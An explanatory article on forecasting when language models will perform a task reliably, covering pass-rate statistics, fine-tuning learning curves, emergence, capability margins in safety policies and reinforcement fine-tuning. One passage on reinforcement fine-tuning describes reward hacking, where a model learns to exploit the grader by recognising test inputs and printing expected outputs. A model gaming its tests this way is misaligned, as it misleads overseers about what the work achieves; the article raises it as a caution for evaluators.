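# Using fine-tuning gains to forecast when an AI model will do a task reliably

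## The question and the quantities used to answer it

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often fail at tasks that their developers want them to do or fear they might one day do. A developer can try to estimate how soon models will succeed at a task by fine-tuning the current model, which means training it a little further on that task. If fine-tuning raises a low success rate substantially, the developer expects a later, more capable model to do the task without special training. Product teams use these forecasts to decide what to build and when, and safety teams use them to judge how close a model is to a dangerous ability.

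Suppose a software company wants a model to translate small programs from an old programming language into a newer one. The team gives the model the same program 100 times and runs automatic tests on each translation. Five translations pass. Few customers would pay for a tool that fails 19 times in 20, so the team can wait for a better model, pay for fine-tuning now, or give up the idea. Its choice depends on three separate questions:

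- Does the model already have the ability, but show it rarely?
- How much more capable would a model have to be before a plain request was enough?
- When will a model that capable exist?

The answers can support different conclusions. The model may already have the ability, so that fine-tuning is worth its cost today, while a general model that needs no fine-tuning is still years away. Or the team may learn that four times the training compute (the total computation used in training) would be enough, but not know whether any developer plans to use that much this year.

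### Pretraining, prompting and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a very large body of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts, and a lower loss means a more capable model. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text and expressed in nats per token. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token, and a loss of 1.8 nats to about 16.5%.

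Researchers often prefer loss to size as a measure of how advanced a model is. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) compared versions of an open model with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, saved at many points during training. At the same loss, models of different sizes did about equally well on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of school maths problems, before and after fine-tuning. But losses from models pretrained on different text are not comparable until someone measures them again on a common text.

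Most people use a finished model by prompting it. They type a request, and the model's weights don't change. In few-shot prompting, the request also includes a few solved examples. The software team might put three old programs and their correct translations before the program it wants translated.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the team supplies worked examples, here pairs of old programs and good translations, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own attempts, a test or a human judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show the ability it has, whether through better prompts, tools or training.

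A new generation of models usually brings more compute, more or better data, and better training methods together. Effective compute puts the gains from better methods on the same scale as compute. In a worked example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency gives a ninefold "effective scaleup".

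New methods do not always affect capabilities in the way extra compute does. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports tests in which judges compared transcripts from pairs of models to predict the capabilities of models half a year newer. The judges underestimated the maths ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the error by only about half. A forecast that extends an old trend can be wrong in the same way when the next generation of models learns by a different method.

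### Pass rate, pass@k and reliability

The pass rate is the share of independent attempts at a task that succeed, so the software team's model has a measured pass rate of 5%. A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task with a true pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, the chance of at least one working translation is about 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick out a working translation. The software team can do this with automatic tests, but a user who asks a chatbot for legal advice has no such check and depends on the pass rate of a single attempt.

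The team does not know p, only that 5 of its 100 attempts passed. Putting the measured rate into the formula gives an answer that is, on average, too low, as Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Their estimator uses the counts directly. With n attempts, of which c succeeded, it is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 100 attempts, 5 successes and k = 10, this gives 41.6%, against 40.1% from the simpler formula.

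Both calculations need independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises treating the test cases within one submission as separate attempts. A translation that passes 5 of 100 tests is one failed attempt, and the team learns very little from it about how often the model would succeed.

A low average pass rate over many tasks is also ambiguous. Suppose the team tries 100 different programs and again finds an average pass rate of 5%. The model might translate every program correctly one time in 20, or it might always translate 5 easy programs and never the other 95. Repeated attempts distinguish the two cases, because pass@50 is about 92% in the first and 5% in the second. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that pass@k adds no information beyond the pass rate for a single task, but does for a set of tasks that vary in difficulty.

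A model does a task reliably if it succeeds often enough for a stated use, so any claim of reliability should specify the required pass rate. A rate of 80% may be enough for a tool whose output a programmer reviews line by line, but a tool that translates programs overnight without supervision may need 99% or more.

Percentages also make it hard to see how far apart such targets are. A common remedy is to convert the pass rate p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Pass rates of 5%, 50%, and 95% have log-odds of −2.9, 0, and +2.9, so an increase from 5% to 50% is the same size as one from 50% to 95%. Going from 95% to 99% adds another 1.7.

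### Emergence: tasks still at chance and tasks already improving

Pretraining loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, but performance on a particular task may stay flat for a long time and then rise. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent when few-shot performance is random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. The emergence point is the pretraining loss at which performance first rises above chance. Chance performance depends on the task. Guessing scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and almost 0% on program translation. Snell and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scores 2.6% on the school maths problems.

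Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, all-or-nothing scores jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For example, if the chance of getting each step of a ten-step task right rises from 60% to 90%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.6% to 35%. Snell and colleagues replied that they still saw emergence on two benchmarks when they scored the probability of the correct answer, and that the result people care about is often all-or-nothing. This is true for the software team, since a translation that nearly works still fails. Schaeffer's argument is still useful to a forecaster, because a smooth score, where one exists, may show progress that the pass rate hides.

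Forecasting is easier once models have begun to improve at the task, because the forecaster can extend the trend. Snell and colleagues cite work by OpenAI that predicted performance of this kind 1,000 times ahead in compute. If every available model is still at chance, the results form a flat line, which is equally consistent with a rise in the next generation and with no rise. Snell and colleagues work around this by fine-tuning, which moves the emergence point towards weaker models, but their forecasts reached at best about four times ahead in compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, gives the same figure.

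The software team's model succeeds 5 times in 100 on a task where guessing never succeeds, so the team is probably just inside the easier situation. The team can run the previous generation of the model on the same program. If the success rate rose from 1% to 5% between generations, the team would have a slope, although a line through two points is weak evidence.

Chance in training adds further uncertainty. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared copies of small models that started from different random weights. Some copies at the smaller sizes never learned to continue a simple repeated pattern, while all ten copies learned it at each of the 160-million-weight and 410-million-weight sizes. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied from copy to copy, which is a reason to state an emergence point as a range. *Capability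 Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports success in forecasting the timing for individual training runs from signals inside the model. Its language-model tests forecast the appearance of one simple internal mechanism, which is very different from learning a task such as program translation.

### Capability margin

Capability margin has no standard definition. A workable one is the distance between a model's current performance on a task and a stated threshold, measured in log-odds, loss or compute. The term has two uses, which give very different numbers.

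For a product team, the threshold is the pass rate at which the product works. If the translation tool needs 95%, a model at 5% has a margin of 5.9 in log-odds.

For a safety team, the threshold is the level at which the model becomes dangerous. This may be much lower, because a malicious user can try repeatedly or train the model further. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, counted a test task as passed after one success in ten tries. If the threshold is a pass rate of 10%, the margin for a model at 5% is only 0.7 in log-odds. That model would still get at least one success in ten tries about 40% of the time.

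A model can still fall below the danger level because it is unreliable. The same policy's class of models not considered likely to cause catastrophe included one that gives bioweapon-related information "too unreliably to be useful in practice". Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, likewise treats danger as a distance to a harmful outcome, which a model can shorten by making that outcome possible or by making it more reliable.

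Developers have tried to quantify this distance, with limited success. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, with new tests after every fourfold increase, so that a model could not cross the danger level between two rounds of testing. In an October 2024 entry in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of the buffer, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for an assessment of whether a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold and for informal forecasts of the next round of test results.

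Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds meant to warn the company when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. It also uses the term "safety buffer". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had objected to that term in earlier wording because the company did not describe the buffer. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a certain margin of it, but also leaves the evaluator to decide the size of the margin.

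The consequences of a mistake also differ. A product team that underestimates its margin loses money and time on a tool that does not work yet. For a safety team, overestimating the margin is more harmful than underestimating it, because the model may then gain the dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready.

### From a measurement to a date

A forecast from fine-tuning gains has four steps. Measuring and fine-tuning help show whether the ability is already present. Extrapolation gives an estimate of how much more capable a model must be to do the task reliably, and dating gives an estimate of when that model will exist.

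1. Measure. The team runs the present model many times, with the best prompt it can find, and records the pass rate.
2. Fine-tune. It trains the model on the task, preferably with several different amounts of data, and measures the pass rate again on problems outside the training set. A large gain from little data suggests that much of the ability was there already.
3. Extrapolate. It uses the gain to estimate how much further a general model must advance, in loss or effective compute, before prompting alone reaches the required pass rate.
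4. Date. It turns that distance into a time, using the recent pace of progress.

The fourth step relies on evidence unrelated to the task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models on a single capability scale, estimates that the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, a gap of 1.1 units would take two years to close, or between 1.6 and 2.4 years across the interval. That range covers only uncertainty about the past trend and does not account for error in the estimated gap or a change of pace. The pace may already have been changing, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in that analysis was a reasoning model.

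## Measuring a low pass rate and what fine-tuning adds to it

A forecast from fine-tuning gains uses the model's pass rates before and after the training, and both are easy to get wrong. A couple of lucky attempts can double a low pass rate, and a time limit that is too short can make the model fail at something it can already do. Fine-tuning can also raise the pass rate without making the model any better at the task.

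### Preparing the tasks and the grader

The software team needs a set of old programs to translate and a grader, the procedure that decides whether a translation passes. It should settle both before training, because the pass rates from before and after training are not comparable if the grader changes in between. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning also recommends building tests before paying for training.

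The team then divides the programs into a training set and a test set. OpenAI recommends taking both from the same collection, with about the same variety of requests and answers in each. A random division may still put one version of a payroll program in the training set and another in the test set. The model can then copy much of the translation, so all versions of a program belong in the same set.

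Leaks of this kind can have a large effect. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues trained a predictor to forecast the course of training runs. They scored it on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than assuming nothing will change. The predictor scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same experiment as the test run, and 0.28 when they removed those runs.

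Next the team should read some failed attempts, since the fault may lie in the test. Will Brown and Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, which provides tools for training models, gave an example in a session described in hamel.dev's *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*. Making the time limits five times longer raised an unchanged model's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 46.3% to 60.97%. Brown and Brand also warn about caps on answer length, too little memory or processing power, and needlessly complicated software around the model.

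### Prompting and tools before training

Before fine-tuning, the team should measure the pass rate using the best prompt and tools it can find. For program translation, that might mean a manual for the old language, a few solved examples and a way for the model to run its own code. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 configurations with five runs of each and found that, on every task, the information given to the model affected the results more than the choice of model did. If the team leaves out the manual and then fine-tunes on examples that teach the same facts, it will credit training with a gain that a longer prompt could have produced.

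The measured gain from fine-tuning also depends on sampling settings. A model chooses each token partly at random, and its temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared a general model, Qwen3-32B, with DeepSWE-preview, a version of it fine-tuned for programming. They ran each model ten times on 500 software repair tasks. At the temperatures that the models' developers recommend, the fine-tuned version solved 34.4% and the original 23.9%. At temperature 0 the fine-tuned version solved 19.2% and the original 22.3%, so testing only at that setting would have made the training look harmful.

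Temperature 0 did not make the results repeatable either. Across all the set-ups Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a model is run only once before training and once after, a gain of two or three points could easily be chance.

### How uncertain a low pass rate is

With few attempts, a measured pass rate is compatible with a wide range of true pass rates. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this range, and it comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The intervals below use the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates them directly from the probability of each possible number of successes.

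| Successes | Attempts | Measured pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 8% to 12% |

Two successes in 20 attempts therefore leave open whether the model almost never succeeds or succeeds about a third of the time. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly here. It gives an interval from −3% to 23% for 2 successes in 20, and one of zero width for no successes, which wrongly implies certainty that the model could never succeed.

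Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated results with a known true rate. Even with 100 data points, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and regard Clopper-Pearson as safe but somewhat too wide. For 2 successes in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 3% to 30%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes a similar comparison on real evaluation data. With 15 pass-or-fail results, Wilson intervals contained the true value 96% of the time, against 86% for the common t-interval.

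A series of attempts with no successes is especially easy to misread, because the pass rate may be low rather than zero. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the tested model had a pass rate of 0.5% on one example problem. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time.

### Many tasks and repeated attempts

The team estimates pass@k for a set of tasks by applying Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), to each task and averaging the results. For a task with n attempts and c successes, the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no successes. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, comes out too low on average when p is the measured pass rate, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem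 to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

The probability that all k attempts succeed can be estimated similarly, as C(c, k) / C(n, k). Comparing it with the probability of at least one success shows how a model's successes are spread across tasks. For the fine-tuned programming model with a pass rate of 34.4%, Bjarnason and colleagues found at least one success in five attempts on 52.9% of the repairs, and five successes on 15.5%. If every repair had been equally hard, the figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The model therefore managed some repairs nearly every time and others hardly ever, so its average pass rate is a poor estimate of its pass rate on most individual repairs.

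This spread also affects the confidence interval. Suppose the software team makes 10 attempts at each of 10 programs and gets 10 successes, all on one easy program. The interval for 10 successes in 100 attempts, 5% to 18%, would be far too narrow for old programs in general. The team has in effect seen one success among 10 programs, for which the interval is 0.3% to 45%. The team should add programs, since more attempts at the same ones would not help much. The standard correction for grouped results is no substitute for more programs, since it also gave unreliable intervals on small data sets in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

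### Expressing the gain in log-odds

Suppose fine-tuning raises the pass rate from 5% to 40%. The log-odds rise from −2.94 to −0.41, a gain of about 2.5. Reaching a 95% pass rate, where the log-odds are +2.94, would take a further gain of about 3.3, so fine-tuning has covered less than half the distance in log-odds from 5% to 95%.

Gains that look small in percentage points can be large on this scale. A rise from 1% to 10% is a gain of 2.4, almost as large as the rise from 5% to 40%.

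For independent attempts, a rough standard error for the gain is

√(1/s₀ + 1/f₀ + 1/s₁ + 1/f₁)

where s and f are the numbers of successes and failures, before training (0) and after it (1). With 5 successes in 100 before and 40 in 100 after, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1.6 to 3.5. With 1 in 20 before and 8 in 20 after, the same measured gain of 2.5 has an interval from 0.3 to 4.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from the handful of successes before training, so the team should spend most of its extra attempts on the untrained model.

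If the untrained model never succeeds, its log-odds have no finite value, so the team can only state a minimum gain. No successes in 100 attempts means a true rate of at most about 3.6%. If the pass rate after training is 40%, the gain in log-odds is at least 2.9, before allowing for the uncertainty in the 40%.

The team should use the same test programs both times and compare the results program by program. Bowyer and colleagues treat such before-and-after measurements as paired data, with each program's change as one observation. Differences in difficulty between programs then largely cancel out.

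### Training on growing amounts of data

A single fine-tuning run shows the gain from only one amount of data. To get a learning curve, the team trains separate copies of the original model on, say, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples and tests every copy on the same unseen programs. It then plots the log-odds against the number of examples.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is closing, accepts as few as 10 examples. OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100. It advises developers to start with about 50 well-made examples and, if those have no effect, to rethink the task or the prompt before collecting more data. If the first 50 help, more may help further.

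A pass rate that climbs only with thousands of fine-tuning examples supports a forecast less well than one that jumps at 50 examples and then flattens. A model that needs thousands of examples is probably learning material it lacked, and a later general model may lack that material too. However, the shape of the curve can't show whether training added the ability or brought out one the model already had.

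The first Codex model, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, is an extreme case. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of the 164 test problems, and after training on code it solved 28.8% with one attempt each. But that training used 100 billion tokens, and Chen and colleagues saw no improvement in the final result when they started from a pretrained language model instead of from scratch, although training converged faster. The gain is therefore very little evidence of how close the original model was to writing programs. Further training on correct standalone functions, like those in the test, raised the score to 37.7%.

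Poor training can also hide a gain. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuned model that scored 20.2% on a four-option knowledge test, which is below chance. The score rose to 48.7% after they reduced the training step size, changed other optimiser settings, and removed near-duplicate and outlying examples. A team that sees no gain should therefore try several training settings before concluding that the task is out of reach.

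The number of passes through the data is one of those settings. In most experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), two passes through half of the examples worked better than one pass through all of them, using the same computation. If the team chooses the number of passes arbitrarily, its learning curve may reflect that choice as much as the amount of data.

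### What a gain can consist of

Part of a gain may come from the model learning the answer format. The model might already translate programs correctly but surround the code with explanations that the automatic tests cannot run, and fine-tuning on a few dozen examples would stop it from adding them. The team can remove this effect in advance by showing the format in the prompt and having the grader extract the code from the answer.

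On tests with a fixed set of answers, a model can also learn base rates (how often each answer is correct). If "yes" is right 70% of the time, a model that learns to always say "yes" scores 70% without reading the questions. To control for this, one can fine-tune another copy on the same examples with the answers shuffled among the questions. That copy can learn the format and the base rates but nothing about the task, so only the gain beyond its score counts.

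Memorised answers are harder to rule out, because the pretraining data may include the test tasks. Chen and colleagues used 164 hand-written problems for this reason, since more than ten public code repositories already contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The software team could use unpublished programs.

Models can also memorise the fine-tuning examples. OpenAI's service saves a copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the data, so a developer can go back to one from before the memorising began. The test score may not reveal the problem. Kang and colleagues found that models given eight passes of supervised fine-tuning scored better than those given two, but visibly worse after both had also been through reinforcement fine-tuning. The loss on held-out examples was a warning sign, because it rose with more passes.

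Reinforcement fine-tuning adds the risk that the model learns to exploit the grader, because training rewards whatever passes. A translated program could recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs without doing the calculation. hamel.dev warns that reinforcement learning will exploit any test that does not reward the right behaviour. For the final measurement, the team should use tests that played no part in training, and a programmer should read a sample of the translations that pass.

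A real improvement should persist under all of these controls and also carry over to a different set-up. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the fine-tuned programming model with the software its developers had used in training, and it solved 34.4% of the repairs. When they tested it with their own software, which it could not have encountered before, it still solved 31.4%.

### Predicting the result before the full run

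Plotting a learning curve with several training settings at each point takes many fine-tuning runs, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result of fine-tuning with less compute. One candidate is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. Across models of different sizes, lower perplexity generally goes with better results after fine-tuning.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds at a fixed model size. They made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion weights by changing its training objective and data mix, then fine-tuned each variant on three kinds of task. For every pair of variants, they predicted which would do better after fine-tuning. Predictions based on perplexity were correct only 33% to 38% of the time, worse than chance. Those based on few-shot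 scores on questions with retrieved documents were correct 70% to 77% of the time, and a classifier that combined five indicators was correct 73% to 75% of the time on variants it had not seen.

One likely reason is that some variants had learned to fill gaps in a text rather than to continue it. Such training can help with fine-tuning but make next-word prediction worse, so pretraining loss may be a poor way to compare models with different training recipes. Zeng and colleagues also found that their best method was right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs whose results differed most, but close to chance for the fifth whose results were most similar.

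Another approach is to start the fine-tuning run and stop it early. *TuneAhead* combines 14 measurements of the training data, such as its size and the share of near-duplicates, with 10 from a probe run of 100 training steps. Luo and colleagues fitted a predictor to past fine-tuning runs of one 7-billion-weight model and tested it on 370 others. Its predictions of the final test score had a typical error of 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% were within 3 points. Extending the early loss curve in a straight line gave a typical error of 7.43 points.

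The accuracy depends on having many earlier runs of the same model. The main predictor used more than 1,300 runs. For two other models, with 400 to 450 runs each, the typical errors were 5.0 and 3.8 points. The software team had one new task and no such history, so it could not expect similar precision. The method suits a company that repeatedly fine-tunes the same model. In a simulated screening that approved only runs with a predicted score of at least 55%, the method saved 58% of the computation and kept 94.5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

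How long should a probe run be? Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

error after a probe of length c ≈ L + K × c^(−α)

L is the error that no amount of probing removes. K sets the size of the part that probing can reduce, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as the probe gets longer. If α is 0.5, a probe four times as long halves the reducible part. The best point to stop is when the further reduction in error no longer justifies more probing.

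The three quantities vary by task. According to Luo, Wang and Tang, a short probe may be enough to judge whether a film review is positive, because most of the answer is already evident in the data. For school maths problems, the useful signs appear later in training, so an early reading can be misleading. On noisy tasks, L is large and a longer probe adds little.

Language models can also make the forecasts. Zhao and colleagues gave 11 of them the first 20% of real training runs, along with the settings and a description of each experiment. On the scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting no further change, the best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves, and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method reliably spotted runs that would fail. For one of the stronger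 models, adding three complete curves from related runs cut the error on loss curves by 39%.

These forecasts are for quantities logged during training, and a better loss or reward does not guarantee a better pass rate on unseen tasks. A good score after one stage of training also does not always lead to a good score after the next. In one experiment by Kang and colleagues, the score after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement fine-tuning. Loss on held-out examples and pass@k at large k predicted the final result considerably better, so the software team should keep the outcome of every attempt to be able to calculate pass@k as well as the pass rate.

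## Why training can turn rare successes into frequent ones

If fine-tuning raises the software team's pass rate from 5% to 40%, the training may have brought out an ability that the model already had but rarely used, or it may have taught the model something new. The team needs to know which happened to make its forecast, because a later general model will not have had the team's training. Most research on this question concerns reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns only from its own attempts.

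### How reinforcement fine-tuning works on one task

For a single old program, the model writes 16 translations, and the grader scores each one 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the translations that passed more likely and the ones that failed less likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to the company's training service, describes the same cycle of sampling, grading and updating, repeated over all the training tasks.

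The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group. For an attempt with score r, the strength of the push is

A = (r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If 1 of the 16 translations passes, the mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The successful translation gets a push of +3.9 and each failed one gets −0.26. If half of them pass, the pushes are +1 and −1, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. But if all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a critical failure mode of the method. The model also learns nothing if all 16 pass.

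For a task with pass rate p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^16, which is called pass@16.

| Pass rate | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Average number of groups needed to get one with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 5% | 56% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, the model learns nothing from more than 98% of the groups, while at 10% it learns from most of them. Each rise in the pass rate makes later groups more informative, so progress tends to be slow at first and then speed up. The software team's model has a pass rate of 5%, so it would already learn from more than half of the groups.

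### Starting from a pass rate of zero

OpenAI tells developers that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate. This holds for all-or-nothing scoring if the model's true success rate is zero. But a model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed occasionally, and a training run often makes far more attempts than the test did, so it may include some successes.

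In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested small models on artificial puzzles that each gave a string of five digits and a sequence of two to four steps to apply to it. Every sequence used two operations, moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. One model, Gemma-3-1B, had learned each operation separately but solved none of 150 test puzzles in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement fine-tuning still raised its average pass rate to 47.6%. Before this fine-tuning, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training puzzles at least once in 64 attempts. Two other small models with the same preparation stayed at zero.

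When complete successes are too rare, partial credit can give the model something to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so the model could not have seen solutions in its pretraining data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each, and training it with all-or-nothing scores made no progress.

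Sun and colleagues then scored each attempt by the share of test cases it passed. This score rose for about 100 training steps and levelled off, while complete solutions remained extremely rare. They then switched back to all-or-nothing scores. The pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly until the model solved nearly every puzzle. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. Even a pass rate of 0.01% would produce a success about once every 13 steps, so a long wait followed by a fast rise is not surprising.

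Partial credit does not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose a little, but the pass rate stayed at zero throughout.

Easier training tasks can also help if they resemble the target. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared it for the target family, which also involved finding patterns. When the intermediate puzzles instead treated the colours as binary numbers, the model's pass rate on the target stayed low. This suggests that the software team could start with short programs that use the same features of the old language as the long ones.

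Supervised fine-tuning can start from a pass rate of zero, because the correct answers come from outside the model. Suppose a task depends on a single choice, which the model gets right with probability p, and training adjusts the log-odds of p. Reinforcement fine-tuning raises p, whose slope against the log-odds is p(1 − p), while supervised fine-tuning raises ln p, whose slope is 1 − p. At a pass rate of 0.1%, these slopes are about 0.001 and 0.999. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the reinforcement slope larger, but it still approaches zero as p does.

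Developers often combine the two methods, using worked examples to produce the first successes and reinforcement to make success frequent. Qu tried this on the digit puzzles. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B after it had learned both operations separately.

| Worked examples of combined operations | Pass rate before reinforcement | Pass rate after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
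| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

With 100 examples, reinforcement also let the model solve many more puzzles within 64 attempts. With 300 examples, the model could already solve most of the puzzles within 64 attempts, and reinforcement mainly made it succeed more often.

### Existing ability or new ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement fine-tuning makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve but does not extend the range of problems it can solve. They gave the original model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. If training had created new ability, the trained model should have solved problems that the original failed to solve even in hundreds of attempts.

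The comparison covered maths, programming and problems with images, mostly using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition maths problems. On those problems, its pass rate rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 problems outside the training set, the pass rate rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition for school students, the original model solved 23 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

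A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to 25 school maths problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one attempt used sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never passes the tests. They have weaker support for their further claim that all the trained models' lines of reasoning already existed in the originals. That claim rests partly on an analysis of only two problems, which measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's answers.

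By contrast, Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and much larger model. It did better than the original model at every number of attempts tested. This fits the difference between the two training methods, since worked solutions can contain steps that the model would not have found by itself.

Sun and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this argument. Their model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving nearly every puzzle, after hundreds of steps in which it seemed to learn almost nothing. Longer training can't fully explain why their result differs from that of Yue and colleagues, whose maths experiment had a lower pass@256 after 450 steps than after 150. The tasks and scoring also differed. Pretraining data includes a great deal of maths, whereas Sun and colleagues invented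 their puzzle language and gave partial credit at the start of training.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this explanation by controlling everything their models learned. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then fine-tuned them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. On problems within the original range, the models' pass rate improved but pass@128 did not. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by as much as 42% on problems beyond the original range. Training on much harder problems did not produce the same gain.

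So the two sides had partly been studying different tasks. Bringing out an ability also can't be sharply separated from creating one, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and with enough attempts even random text would contain a correct solution. A more useful question for a forecaster is whether the original model can succeed within a practical number of attempts.

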